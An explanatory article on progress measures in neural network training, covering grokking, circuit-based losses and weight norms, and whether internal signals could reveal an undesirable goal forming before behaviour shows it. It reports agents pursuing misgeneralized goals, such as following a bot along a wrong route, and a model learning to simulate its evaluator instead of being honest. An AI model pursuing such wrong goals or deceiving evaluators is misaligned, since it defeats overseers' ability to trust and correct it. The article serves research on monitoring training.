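# Measuring hidden progress in training when the final mechanism is unknown

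## How progress measures were built from a known algorithm

A progress measure is a number that researchers compute from a neural network's internals during training, and that changes smoothly before the network's visible behaviour does. Such measures are of interest because a network can learn something long before its behaviour shows it. The new ability or fault can then appear within a short stretch of training, so people who monitor only behaviour notice it late.

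The best-understood progress measures come from tiny networks that do arithmetic. Before defining these measures, researchers had worked out the complete procedure by which the trained network reaches its answers. Nobody has such an account for most things a network might learn, including an undesirable goal. So it matters which parts of the arithmetic measures depend on knowing the finished procedure and which can be used without it.

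### Training, memorizing and grokking

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs examples with known answers through the network and changes the weights slightly at each step to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. The training loss is the average over the examples used to make these changes. The test loss is the average over examples held back from training, so it falls only if the network has learned something that applies to new cases. Researchers usually save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, which let them compute quantities for earlier points in training, even quantities they hadn't thought of at the time. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the changes that lower the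 loss keep restoring it.

Training and test loss usually fall more or less together. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found an exception when they trained small networks to fill in the tables of mathematical operations, with every number presented as an arbitrary symbol. On division modulo 97, with half the table as training data, accuracy on the training half was close to perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the other half barely rose above chance until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They called this delayed and often abrupt generalization grokking.

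The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. For a table of permutations, with about 25 to 30% of the entries available for training, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. Of the interventions tested, weight decay helped most, requiring less than half as much data as most of the others.

For most of such a run, accuracy on unseen cases doesn't predict the later improvement. Either the network makes no progress until it finds a solution by chance, or it makes progress that accuracy doesn't measure.

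### Hidden progress on sparse parities

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a task where luck seemed a plausible explanation for sudden learning. The input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, and the network has to discover which k. With 50 bits and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess with two of the three bits right has zero correlation with the label, the same as a guess with none right. Small networks learn the task anyway. Their error typically stays at chance for a long time and then drops quickly.

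No run succeeded early over a million trials, though some should have if training were a random search. Runs that started from the same initial weights but saw different random data took about the same time to succeed, which is also hard to explain by luck. Barak and colleagues' explanation, which they proved for some simplified cases, is that the first gradient (the direction in which training pushes the weights) is already slightly stronger on the k relevant bits than on the rest. They call this difference a Fourier gap. Each step adds a little of it to the weights, so the relevant weights grow steadily, but the error begins to fall only when they have outgrown all the irrelevant ones.

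Barak and colleagues introduced the term "progress measure" to the field, defining it as any function of the training state that predicts how much time remains until the network succeeds. They noted that this definition is very permissive. For a program that checks the possible subsets one after another in a fixed order, the step counter is a progress measure. They wanted the concept mainly to refute the random-search explanation, and a permissive definition was enough for that.

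They plotted two kinds of quantity. One was the size of the weights on the relevant bits, which nobody can identify without knowing the solution. The other was the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, ‖w_t − w_0‖_∞. Random noise moves a weight by an amount that grows like the square root of time, while a steady push moves it in proportion to time, so the effect of a steady push eventually stands out. A researcher could compute this second quantity without knowing which bits matter, but the reason to trust it came from the theory of how networks learn this particular task.

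*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) made the earlier definition stricter by requiring the quantity to precede the transition, vary more smoothly than it, and have a causal link to it. *Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave a looser, formal definition, under which a function of the weights and the step number counts if some rule turns its value into 1 when the phenomenon occurs and 0 when it doesn't. Test loss would meet this looser definition, but the stricter one is the useful one for anyone who wants warning of a transition.

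### The algorithm inside a small network

Nanda and colleagues studied a network that adds modulo 113. It receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and 112, and the correct output is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so 50 and 80 give 17. The network is a transformer, the architecture used in today's language models, with a single layer. An embedding table turns each number into a list of 128 values. An attention step combines the information about a and b, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 neurons transforms the result, and a final matrix produces a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers.

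The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each consisting of one pass through the training data and one update of the weights. The network fitted its training pairs quickly, but accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs.

The first clue to what the network had learned was that almost everything inside it is periodic. As the input a goes from 0 to 112, the embeddings, the attention pattern and the neuron activations rise and fall in regular waves. A Fourier transform, which rewrites any table of numbers as a sum of waves, showed that only a handful of frequencies matter. These key frequencies were k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 for this network. With ω = 2πk/113, the network's procedure for one frequency is as follows.

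1. The embedding table turns a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and does the same for b. This places each number at an angle on a circle.
2. The attention step and the MLP multiply these values and combine the products into cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb), and likewise sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb). The two angles have now been added.
3. For each candidate answer c, the last matrices compute cos(ω(a + b − c)), which again needs only the values from the previous step and fixed multipliers cos(ωc) and sin(ωc).
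4. The network adds up the results for all the key frequencies, and the total is the logit of c.

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct c always gets the highest score. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. In the 50 + 80 example, where the answer is 17, the correct answer scores 1 at frequency 14, but the wrong answer 9 scores 0.998. Using several frequencies widens the margin because the waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. At frequency 35, for example, 9 scores −0.990. Summed over all five frequencies with equal weights, 17 gets 5 points, while 9 gets about 1.4 and another near miss, 1, gets about 2.6.

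The evidence that the network actually uses this algorithm is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits, and 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a simple formula in a single frequency. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raises the loss markedly, while deleting everything except the key frequencies lowers the test loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed from the MLP's output the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing.

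### Two losses made from the algorithm

Those deletions tested the finished network. Repeating them on every earlier checkpoint gives a progress measure.

The restricted loss measures how well a checkpoint would do using only the final algorithm. To compute it, one runs the checkpoint on all 12,769 input pairs, which gives a 113 by 113 table of logits for each candidate answer, indexed by the inputs a and b. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites each table as a sum of waves in a and b. One keeps the constant term and 20 others, the four products of sines and cosines for each of the five key frequencies, and sets the remaining thousands to zero. One then converts the result back into logits and calculates the loss as usual.

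The excluded loss does the opposite, removing the key terms and keeping all the others, and is measured only on the training pairs. A network that has memorized those pairs should have that knowledge spread thinly over the whole range of waves, so removing a few should hardly hurt its performance, whereas a network that relies on the algorithm loses nearly all of its ability to predict the answers.

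An invented example makes the logic easier to see. Suppose the algorithm lifts the correct answer above all other answers by g on every pair. Suppose memorization lifts the correct answer by m on training pairs, but lifts some wrong answer by m on each unseen pair. Assume also that the key terms contain all of the algorithm's effect and none of memorization's. With 113 candidate answers, a lead of x for the correct answer gives a loss of ln(1 + 112e^(−x)).

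| Memorization m | Algorithm g | Training loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Answer on an unseen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0007 | 4.73 | 0.0007 | wrong |
| 8 | 4 | 0.0007 | 1.12 | 0.04 | wrong |
| 4 | 8 | 0.0007 | 0.04 | 1.12 | right |
| 0 | 12 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 4.73 | right |

Between the first row and the second, the restricted loss falls by three quarters with no visible change in the network's behaviour. The training loss stays the same, and the network still fails on the unseen pair.

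### What happened during training

The real curves show three phases in the run, which Nanda and colleagues call memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation.) Besides the two losses, they tracked a Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, which here measures how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies.

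| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls with the training loss | nearly flat |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises | rises slowly |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off | rises sharply |

The middle row is surprising because the network spent 8,000 epochs replacing memorized answers with a circuit that computes them, while neither the training loss nor the test loss reflected the change. The circuit had been in place for a while before the test loss dropped. Leftover memorized material had been adding noise on unseen pairs, and the test loss improved suddenly when that material was removed. The restricted loss could fall earlier because it artificially excludes this noise.

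Weight decay seems to drive the whole process. The sum of the squared weights falls during circuit formation and falls steeply during cleanup, which is consistent with the idea that the algorithm fits the training data with smaller weights than memorization does. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) goes further and explains grokking itself by the weight norm, the square root of that sum. When Nanda and colleagues switched weight decay off, their network never grokked and its excluded loss never rose, which is decent evidence of a causal link, at least in this setup. Grokking doesn't always need weight decay, since the million-step run of Power and colleagues used none. Nanda and colleagues suspect that certain optimizer instabilities play the same role in such runs.

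Grokking also depended on the amount of training data. The network grokked when trained on 30 to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more, it generalized immediately, so no gap opened between training and test loss. With 10 or 20%, it had not generalized after 40,000 epochs.

### Where the finished algorithm enters

Although their formulas don't show it, both losses depend on the final network, because they use a list of key frequencies taken from it. Nanda and colleagues obtained the list by applying a Fourier transform to the matrix that leads from the final network's neurons to its logits and noting which frequencies had more than trivial weight. Nobody could have drawn their curve of the restricted loss when that run was at epoch 5,000, because the list did not exist yet.

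A list of key frequencies from one run also can't be reused for another. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the original only in their random starting point. All four used the same algorithm, but their key frequencies were 2, 9, 19 and 31 in the first; 40, 44 and 53 in the second; 31, 45, 49 and 52 in the third; and 17, 32, 42 and 51 in the fourth. The original list shares one frequency with each of the last two and none with the first two. A restricted loss that used the wrong network's list would keep waves that the network hardly uses and remove the ones it relies on.

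In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues mention a way around this part of the problem. Frequencies k and 113 − k give the same wave, so there are only 56 to consider. One can compute the excluded loss separately for each of them and take the largest value. They report that the resulting curves look broadly similar to the originals. This variant doesn't need the final network, so in principle one could track it during training.

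The version in the footnote still requires knowing that waves in a and b are the right things to delete. That knowledge came from hindsight, months later, after somebody had taken a trained network apart and found sines and cosines in it. The excluded loss also assumes that memorized knowledge is spread evenly over the waves, which makes sense only once waves are being considered. The original measures therefore depend on hindsight for both the kind of component and the particular components that this run would end up using. The footnote removes only the second dependence.

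The other quantities from the same experiment suggest that knowing less has a price. The Gini coefficient requires the Fourier transform but no list of frequencies, and its sharp rise comes only during cleanup, together with the drop in test loss. Gu and colleagues find Fourier-based measures overly complex and propose a much simpler one for modular arithmetic, the average distance between the embeddings of successive numbers:

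MED = (1/p) Σ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖,

where p is the modulus, φ(i) is the embedding of the number i, and the sum runs once round the circle. This needs no Fourier transform. It does need to know that 8 comes after 7, which is information about the task that the network never receives, since its inputs are arbitrary symbols. And Gu and colleagues recommend it because it changes almost exactly as the test loss does. That makes it a convenient stand-in for the test loss. It also means that the lead time, the number of steps between the signal and the change in behaviour, must be close to nothing.

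Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply only to small networks on one task, and that even there they required a good deal of manual analysis. They think larger models will need either automated analysis or progress measures that do not depend on the task, perhaps developed on small networks whose workings are already understood.

The other limit is that the measures do not predict when the change will come. The restricted loss falls for thousands of epochs before the test loss moves, but nothing in its curve marks the point at which the test loss must follow. Nanda and colleagues say they lack a general notion of criticality that would let them predict that point. Their additional runs show that the timing varies. In all five networks, memorization was over by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases ended at different times. Someone who saw the excluded loss begin to climb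 could have correctly concluded that a change was under way, but would have had little idea how long it would take.

### From modular addition to other groups

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) showed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the approach extends somewhat beyond addition on a circle, which happens to suit sines and cosines. They trained networks on group operations. A group is, roughly, a set of reversible actions that can be carried out one after another. The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition, and so do the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which were their main example.

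A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues found in their networks turns the inputs a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is highest when c is the correct answer. The algorithm for addition modulo 113 is a special case in which the matrices are rotations, each frequency is one representation, and the trace is 2cos(ω(a + b − c)).

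Chughtai and colleagues used the same two losses but made their deletions in the activations of the hidden neurons, whereas Nanda and colleagues had made theirs in the logits. For the restricted loss, they kept only what corresponds to ρ(ab) in the representations that the final network uses, a 17-dimensional part of a 128-dimensional space. For the excluded loss, they removed that part and, as before, used only training data. On the rearrangements of five objects, memorization lasted until about epoch 2,000, circuit formation from 2,200 to 87,000, and cleanup from 87,000 to 120,000. The excluded loss rose during circuit formation, and the restricted loss began to fall before the test loss dropped.

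The events occur in the same order as before, on a task with quite different mathematics, and this supports the method. However, the method still depends on hindsight. Over 50 runs on this group, the networks learned different representations and different numbers of them, most often two but sometimes more. In a separate run, test performance improved in two distinct jumps because the network learned different representations at different times. Group theory gives a complete list of the representations a network of this sort could learn, but it doesn't predict which ones a given run will learn. Without that list, it would be hard even to know what to keep and what to delete.

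More recent practice still largely follows this pattern. Surveying the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues report that researchers typically derive a progress measure by analysing the mechanism at the end of training, then apply it to earlier checkpoints. They describe grokking as the setting where progress measures have been demonstrated most completely. They also warn that no study has shown the quantitative results to carry over to large-scale language model training, where the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data are all different.

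The survey cites studies of language models in which an internal structure formed before the ability that depends on it. In one, attention patterns that follow grammatical relations appeared before scores on a grammar test improved. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance on factual knowledge was still on a plateau. Both studies tracked a structure that researchers could already name. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for early warning from a model's internals is retrospective, and that such signals need to be tested on transitions that haven't happened yet before anyone relies on them.

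## What is missing when the thing being learned is a goal

Modular addition has one correct answer for every pair of inputs, and Nanda and colleagues had worked out how their finished network computes it. When a network is learning a goal, researchers have neither a single correct answer for each input nor a known final mechanism to start from.

A network that has memorized its training pairs and one that has learned to add give the same answers on those pairs. Anyone can tell them apart by testing the remaining pairs, because the list of inputs is finite and the correct answers are known. Two candidate goals can also lead to the same behavior in training, but the situations that would distinguish them may be ones that nobody has thought to try.

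### Goals that look alike in training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) shows that training can reward several different goals equally. In reinforcement learning, a network (the agent) chooses actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Brown and Young rewarded each agent for reaching one kind of object in a small maze, such as a red cross. An agent that always goes to the red cross might be heading for anything red, any cross, or only red crosses, and it earns the same reward in each case.

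They then put the agents in mazes with two objects, some with colours and shapes the agents had never seen, and recorded which object each agent reached first. A single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Agents trained on one object and then on another still favoured features of the first, even when the second stage didn't reward those features. So two agents with the same latest reward can end up with different goals because of their earlier training.

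More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when a reward function is inferred from data such as an agent's behaviour, several reward functions typically fit even an infinite amount of data. This is often harmless in a given application, where all the candidates may lead to the same outcome, but not when conditions change. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that a system trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct.

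The resulting failure is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as an agent keeping its capabilities in a new situation but pursuing the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave a stricter definition in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The model must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do so, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead.

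Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated landscape with coloured spheres. It earned reward for visiting the spheres in the right order, which changed from episode to episode, and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, an expert bot took the right route and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong route. The agent followed this bot past the obstacles just as skilfully, even though its inputs included its past rewards, and it collected so many penalties that it scored far worse than if it had stood still. By contrast, when they flipped the agent's view upside down, its capability failed and it got stuck near the top of the map.

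The reward in this experiment was correct throughout. "Follow the bot" and "visit the spheres in the right order" produced the same behaviour as long as the bot was an expert.

The definition concerns only behaviour, and Shah and colleagues state that it doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally. That is reasonable for a definition but awkward for anyone building a progress measure, who needs something inside the network to track.

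### No finished mechanism to work back from

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) describe what may be the nearest thing to a mechanism for a goal in a large model. They gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model prompts that listed two to four small programming tasks, such as checking a list for palindromes. The outputs of 122 attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a text, indicated which task the model would do next. From these outputs, the researchers could generate a plain-English description of the next operation. Three tokens (short pieces of text) before the relevant code began, the description matched what the model went on to write about 90% of the time. Copying the outputs into a program in another language usually made the model carry out the same operation there.

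This is still only part of a mechanism. When Sen Sharma and colleagues cut the 122 heads off from the task description, the model could still do the next task about as well as before, so other heads can evidently do the same work. Performance dropped sharply only when they cut off 250. The prompt also stated these goals, so the researchers knew what to look for, but nobody has written down the goal that a model picks up in training. The researchers report that the same heads gave informative readouts about the intentions of a misaligned model, which is encouraging but much less than the step-by-step account available for addition.

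There may be no single mechanism behind a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that different systems can pursue the same goal by radically different means, and that even one system may contain several algorithms for it. A goal also need not lie entirely inside the agent, since the environment partly defines it. The coding model fits this fairly well, as Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps rereading the goal from its prompt instead of carrying it forward internally.

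### How much a measure must be told

Progress measures differ in how much a researcher has to know before computing them. The table lists six, starting with the one that requires the most knowledge.

| What must be known | Example of a measure | What the researcher supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The final circuit | Restricted loss for modular addition | The trained network's key frequencies |
| The correct rule, but not the circuit | Restricted loss for matching parities | The pattern of right answers over all inputs |
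| The final checkpoint, or another late one | Test-loss barrier | Two late checkpoints and a test set |
| The task's labels | Critical dimension | The correct class of each input |
| The training loss or reward | Local learning coefficient | The loss or reward used in training |
| Nothing beyond the weights | Weight norm | A checkpoint |

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, computed a restricted loss without knowing the circuit. Their network received two numbers, each with 48 possible values, and had to decide whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). On a grid of all input pairs, the right answers form a checkerboard. Lin and Wang kept the part of the network's output that matched the checkerboard, plus a constant, and deleted the rest. For a goal, the equivalent would be to write down a suspected one, such as "follow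 the other bot", and measure how much of the agent's behaviour it explains at each checkpoint. This works only for goals that somebody already suspects.

The test-loss barrier, which Lin and Wang also use, compares two sets of weights from late in training by measuring the test loss at points on the straight line between them. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends. If the ends have losses of 0.1 and 0.3, the interpolated loss at the midpoint is 0.2, so an actual loss of 0.9 there is an excess of 0.7. A high barrier suggests that the two networks work differently, but Barez and colleagues caution that the absence of a barrier doesn't guarantee that they work the same way. Because the barrier needs checkpoints from late in the run, it can help reconstruct what happened but can't give warning at the time. It also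 needs labelled test data, so the order of the rungs is only rough.

The word "task-agnostic" can mislead here. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, apply it to four kinds of measure that all use the class labels. One is the critical dimension. They group the network's internal representations of its inputs by correct answer and project them at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the groups at least half the time. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the measures use labels, and by "task-agnostic" they mean that the measures use nothing else about the task, such as the structure of arithmetic. They also call an earlier explanation of grokking task-agnostic, although one of its two main ingredients is how well the untrained network already lines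 up with the labels.

That usage is harmless for arithmetic because every input comes with its answer, but nobody has labels for which goal an agent is pursuing. To compute a critical dimension for the goal of the agent among the spheres, someone would have to separate the situations in which it follows the bot from those in which it seeks the right order, but in training these are the same situations.

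The two lowest rungs, the local learning coefficient (LLC) and the weight norm, avoid this difficulty. The LLC measures how complex a solution is, and estimating it requires only the training loss or its counterpart for agents. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) computes it from an agent's reward. The weight norm requires only the model's weights.

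For goals, the most important division in the table comes after the second row. All the measures below that row are label-agnostic, meaning a researcher can compute them without naming the mechanism or goal. "Label" here refers to the name of the mechanism or goal, so a measure that uses the task's own class labels still qualifies.

### Four tests

A measure that requires little information may not be very useful. Four questions help decide whether a measure would be useful for tracking a goal as it forms.

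1. Does it move early? The lead time has to be long enough for somebody to act. The average embedding distance of Gu and colleagues, which moves with the test loss, fails here.
2. Does it stay quiet when nothing relevant changes? Networks go on changing internally even while they behave the same. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which new components take over an algorithm while the algorithm itself persists. A measure that reacts to every such reshuffle will raise false alarms. To find out, researchers need training runs, or stretches of them, in which the goal stays put.
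3. Does intervening on it change the outcome? The survey's best example concerns induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. They form in a narrow window of training, just as models get much better at using context. Deleting them from a finished model shows only that the finished model needs them. Researchers therefore altered the architecture so that the circuit could form more easily. One-layer models then acquired an ability they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the transition came earlier.
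4. Does it identify what changed, or only that something did? A fall in the restricted loss points to a particular algorithm, because that algorithm is part of its definition. A jump in the weight norm points to nothing in particular. Even an exact date may not lead to the responsible part, since a sharp jump in ability can come from many attention heads that each change gradually.

Label-agnostic measures, which need the least information, are at a disadvantage on the fourth test because a measure usually identifies what its designer built into it.

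### Transitions first, goals afterwards

Supporters of a research programme called developmental interpretability think they can make progress despite that disadvantage. They want to find transitions first and interpret them afterwards. A transition is a comparatively rapid change between two longer periods in which a model, or a measure of it, is stable. If most of the important structure forms in transitions, researchers can use a generic signal to decide which stretches of training to analyse in detail. Between transitions, change should be slow enough for ordinary testing to track. The programme's most ambitious aim is to let developers halt or redirect a run when a bad goal begins to form.

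*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the programme's theoretical approach, which is to treat training as an idealized process of updating probabilities over possible weights, predict stages using a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, and test those predictions on real networks. According to the theory, the favoured solution can switch suddenly from a simple, less accurate one to a more complex and accurate one as data accumulate.

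Elliott and colleagues think an early policy (a rule for choosing actions) can differ in kind from a later one, whereas the usual view is that training refines and adds to what an agent already does. They think a simple policy with the wrong goal can persist until there is enough data to favour a more complex one, and that goal misgeneralization is arguably a case of this.

In AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, described language models of about three million parameters whose training divided into four or five stages, mostly invisible in the loss curve. Murfet hopes eventually to measure which structures in a network are deep and which are shallow. Good behaviour that developers instil through extra training data may be shallow, and so among the first things to break when conditions change. Murfet acknowledged that it was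 unclear whether such stages matter in very large models, and that the step from the idealized theory to ordinary training had no rigorous justification. Elliott and colleagues still list that step as an open problem in 2026.

A generic signal doesn't show whether an agent's goal or its skill has changed. The agent among the spheres might get much better at steering around obstacles, or it might switch from finding the order for itself to following the bot. Both changes would raise its reward, and both could make the signal jump. Elliott and colleagues followed an agent through several phases. The LLC rose when the phase changed, but the researchers had to recognize each phase by comparing the agent's moves with policies they had described by hand.

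Mistaking one kind of change for the other could lead to the wrong response. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a world model and a reward estimate. Improving the world model makes the agent more competent, but if the reward estimate is biased, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse.

The objection has limits, though, because behaviour doesn't always separate goals from skills either. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that in realistic settings a wrong goal often causes capability failures too. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. As it became better at chopping, it cleared nearly all of them, earned almost nothing for a long time and eventually learned to leave enough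 standing. Shah and colleagues say the early agent had a misgeneralized goal of chopping as fast as possible. One could also say that it wanted a large harvest all along but hadn't yet learned to manage a forest.

Supporters of developmental interpretability leave this distinction to the second step, so it would be unfair to fault the approach because a single curve doesn't make it. Their case depends on whether the second step is practical. Suppose a detector, the rule that turns a measure's curve into a list of transitions, flags three transitions in a run. Somebody can then test the agent before and after each one in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behavior, much as Brown and Young did with pairs of objects. If the detector flags three hundred, or if the goal drifts without any transition, it saves very little work. Even when there are few transitions, somebody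 still has to think of the right candidate goals to test.

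## Weight norms and other statistics of the weights

The weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, can be computed from a checkpoint alone. In some well-studied cases, it falls as a network generalizes. If it did so everywhere, researchers could detect generalization without knowing anything about the mechanism.

### Why the norm should fall

The expectation comes from the way weight decay acts on a network that has already fitted its training data.

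1. Early in training, the network memorizes its examples. This takes large weights, so the norm rises.
2. Once the training loss is close to zero, the updates that lower it become small, but weight decay continues at full strength. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, common settings in these experiments, every weight shrinks by 0.1% per step. A weight that nothing restores halves in about 700 steps.
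3. Suppose a general circuit can produce the same answers with smaller weights. Moving work from the memorized solution to the general one then lowers the norm without raising the training loss, so weight decay favours the move.
4. The norm falls as the work shifts, and test accuracy rises once the general circuit outweighs what is left of the memorized one.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) built their account in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* on the third step. They call a circuit efficient if it raises the correct answer's logit a lot for a given weight norm. A memorizing circuit has to store each example separately, so it needs more norm as the training set grows, while a general circuit does not.

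Suppose each memorized pair adds 1 to the sum of squared weights, and the general circuit adds 400 however many pairs there are. With 1,000 training pairs, switching from memorizing to the general circuit lowers the weight norm from √1,000, about 31.6, to 20. With 300 pairs, memorizing gives the smaller norm, so weight decay favours it. The two norms are equal at 400 pairs, which is the critical dataset size in this example. Varma and colleagues found that a network that had already grokked lost its ability to generalize when they retrained it on fewer examples than the critical size. They called this ungrokking. Near the critical size, some networks generalized late and only partially.

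Liu and colleagues had earlier explained the delay without referring to circuits. They plotted loss against weight norm and found that the training loss is L-shaped, high when the norm is below some value w_c and close to zero above it. The test loss is U-shaped, low only in a shell around w_c that they called the Goldilocks zone. A network that starts with large weights soon fits its training data at a norm well above w_c. Weight decay then slowly reduces the norm, with training loss still near zero, until the network reaches the zone. If the norm shrinks at a rate γ, this takes about (1/γ) ln(w₀/w_c) steps from a starting norm w₀. They also produced grokking on ordinary image data by enlarging the initial weights.

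### Holding the norm fixed

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested whether small MLPs learning modular addition need a particular weight norm to generalize. In ordinary runs, the norm peaked within a few hundred steps and then fell. For addition modulo 59, it was between 54.8 and 56.4 when test accuracy reached 90%, whether the network had trained on 30% of the pairs or 65%. The researchers then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. If generalization required a particular norm, a network held at a higher one should never generalize.

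| Held norm | Relative to the usual value | Median steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at all four norms, although a few runs at the highest norm had not generalized when training stopped at 30,000 steps. Over most of this range, each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the time before generalization. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back.

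So the norm has a causal influence on when these networks generalize, but there is no critical value that they must reach. The norm at which they usually generalize also depends on the setup. It was about 49, 55 and 63 at weight decays of 3, 1 and 0.3, and it rose with the modulus. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found a similar pattern. Five networks of the same width, including both MLPs and transformers, generalized when their root-mean-square weight was between 0.016 and 0.025, even though their delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps, but a narrower network generalized at 0.070. These figures come from one run per configuration. To use such a value as an alarm, a researcher would need earlier runs with the same width, task and weight decay that had already generalized.

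Normalization layers cause another difficulty. They rescale a network's activations to a standard size, so doubling the weights just before one leaves the output unchanged. When Truong, Doan and colleagues added these layers to a small transformer, the total weight norm at generalization was no longer consistent across runs, and only the norm of the last matrix, which comes after the final normalization, remained consistent. Nearly all large language models have normalization layers, so much of their total weight norm doesn't affect what they compute.

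### Runs in which the norm stays level or rises

Lin and Wang report a counterexample from their parity-matching task. In one typical run, the network fitted the training data by epoch 375 but reached 95% test accuracy only around epoch 9,600. Throughout the plateau, the weight norm, averaged over 30 runs, stayed within about 4% of its value when the network first fitted the training data. It began a sustained decline only at about the time the test loss started to improve, so the decline gave almost no advance warning of the improvement.

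Weight decay was strong throughout these runs. According to Lin and Wang, the norm stayed level because the updates that lower the loss enlarged the weights about as fast as weight decay shrank them, so the weights can change a lot while the norm stays level. They chose the 30 runs from 1,000 for their long plateaus and sharp transitions, and most runs on this task look different. On sparse parity and modular addition, the norm fell earlier, in line with the inflections that Nanda and colleagues saw.

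The norm can also rise. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, trained a small network on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and subtracted a tiny multiple of the squared norm from the loss:

L′ = L − δ Σ w², with δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

This rewards large weights, and the network grokked even though the norm kept growing. The listed settings include a weight decay of 0.01, so the experiment shows that grokking can happen without a falling norm, but not that it can happen without weight decay. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, set weight decay to zero on a similar task and again saw grokking with a rising norm.

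Even on modular addition, the weight norm doesn't consistently rise or fall as networks generalize. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained one-layer transformers with a weight decay of 1. The norm rose during memorization and then levelled off, and the networks generalized while it was high. The same lead author's MLPs had generalized while their norm was falling.

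### Equal norms, different functions

Even if a norm changed at the right time, it would not identify what had changed in the model. For example, a hypothetical agent might score every object and walk towards the one with the highest score. An object's score is the sum of two weights, one included only if the object is red and the other only if it is a cross. In training, the agent has to give red crosses a score of 1.

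| Network | Weight for red | Weight for cross | Norm | Red cross | Red ball | Blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

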